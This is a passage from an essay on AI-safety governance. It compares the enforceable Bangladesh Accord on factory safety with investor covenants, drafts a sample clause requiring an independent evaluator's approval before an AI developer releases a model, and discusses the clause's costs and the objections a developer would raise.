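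The inspections have continued. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and shows that, by 30 June, inspectors had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 findings. By September, 300 brands had signed the current agreement.

It is harder to show how much of this progress came from making the promises enforceable. The Clean Clothes Campaign compared the Accord with a government programme in which 346 of 400 factories had completed less than 20% of their repairs, while the Accord's factories had completed 89% of theirs. But the Accord's factories supplied large foreign brands and may have had more money. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a scheme run by North American retailers, reported finishing 93% of its repairs by the end of 2018, although unions had no right to enforce it. The threat of losing foreign customers was probably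 a major reason both schemes worked.

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020) found that working conditions improved after Rana Plaza, but VoxEU's summary of the research suggests that factories may have offset the cost through lower wages and less job security for women. The study measured the combined effect of several changes, including a higher minimum wage, so it does not isolate the Accord's effect.

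The unions could sue because they had no sales to lose and their members' lives were at risk. A brand could drop one unsafe factory at little cost because it had many others. An investor in an AI developer is in neither position, so a safety covenant would need to let someone else decide whether to enforce it.

### The evaluator clause, rewritten

In the simple clause that required an evaluator's report before release, the investor could excuse any breach in writing. A stronger version might read:

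1. The Developer shall not release a Covered Model, or use one in its own business, until the Evaluator has confirmed in a published report that the model meets the Safety Standard dated 1 January 2027.
2. A Covered Model is any model that exceeds the computing threshold in Schedule 1, and any update that the Evaluator considers materially more capable.
3. The Developer shall give the Evaluator full access to each Covered Model for testing at least 60 days before its planned release or use. If the Evaluator has not reported by then, either side may ask the Expert to decide within 21 days whether the model meets the Safety Standard. The Expert's approval has the same effect as the Evaluator's.
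4. If the Developer breaches paragraph 1, the Investors' duty to pay further instalments stops automatically. It resumes when the Trustee confirms that the Developer has corrected the breach.
5. The Trustee may ask a court to stop a release. At signing, the Developer shall pay $20 million into a fund for the Trustee's costs.
6. No waiver or amendment takes effect unless the Trustee signs it and has published its reasons at least 14 days earlier.
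7. If the Trustee does not act within ten days of learning of a breach, Investors with 10% of the shares sold under this agreement may act in its place.
8. This clause lasts until 31 December 2031, even if the Developer buys back the Investors' shares.

The developer now needs the evaluator's approval, not just a report. According to Ball, developers update their models almost weekly, so a product's name is a poor guide to what has changed. Paragraph 2 deals with this problem. The clause also covers models the developer uses only in-house, but it still depends on the parties agreeing on a good safety standard.

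The automatic stop in paragraph 4 works only while the investors still have money to pay out. After that, the court order in paragraph 5 would be the main protection.

In return, a developer would want the evaluator to keep model weights and dangerous test results secret, and would want an exception for urgent security fixes. It would also want any revenue targets in its other contracts to move back by the length of a safety delay, so that it did not lose one investor's funding by keeping its promise to another.

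The developer would probably ask for cheaper funding too. If it expected one 30-day delay every four years, and each delay cost $411 million in sales, the clause would cost it about $103 million a year. To offset that, the interest rate on $10 billion of debt would have to fall by about one percentage point. An ordinary lender has little reason to offer such a discount when most of the benefit goes to the public, but a government or a foundation might.

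The developer might also want the kind of protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes, which only the law can provide. And it would worry that competitors that had not signed could release their models first, so it might insist that the clause take effect only when its main rivals accept the same terms. That would make signing much less risky for the developer, but any of them could then block the clause by refusing to sign.
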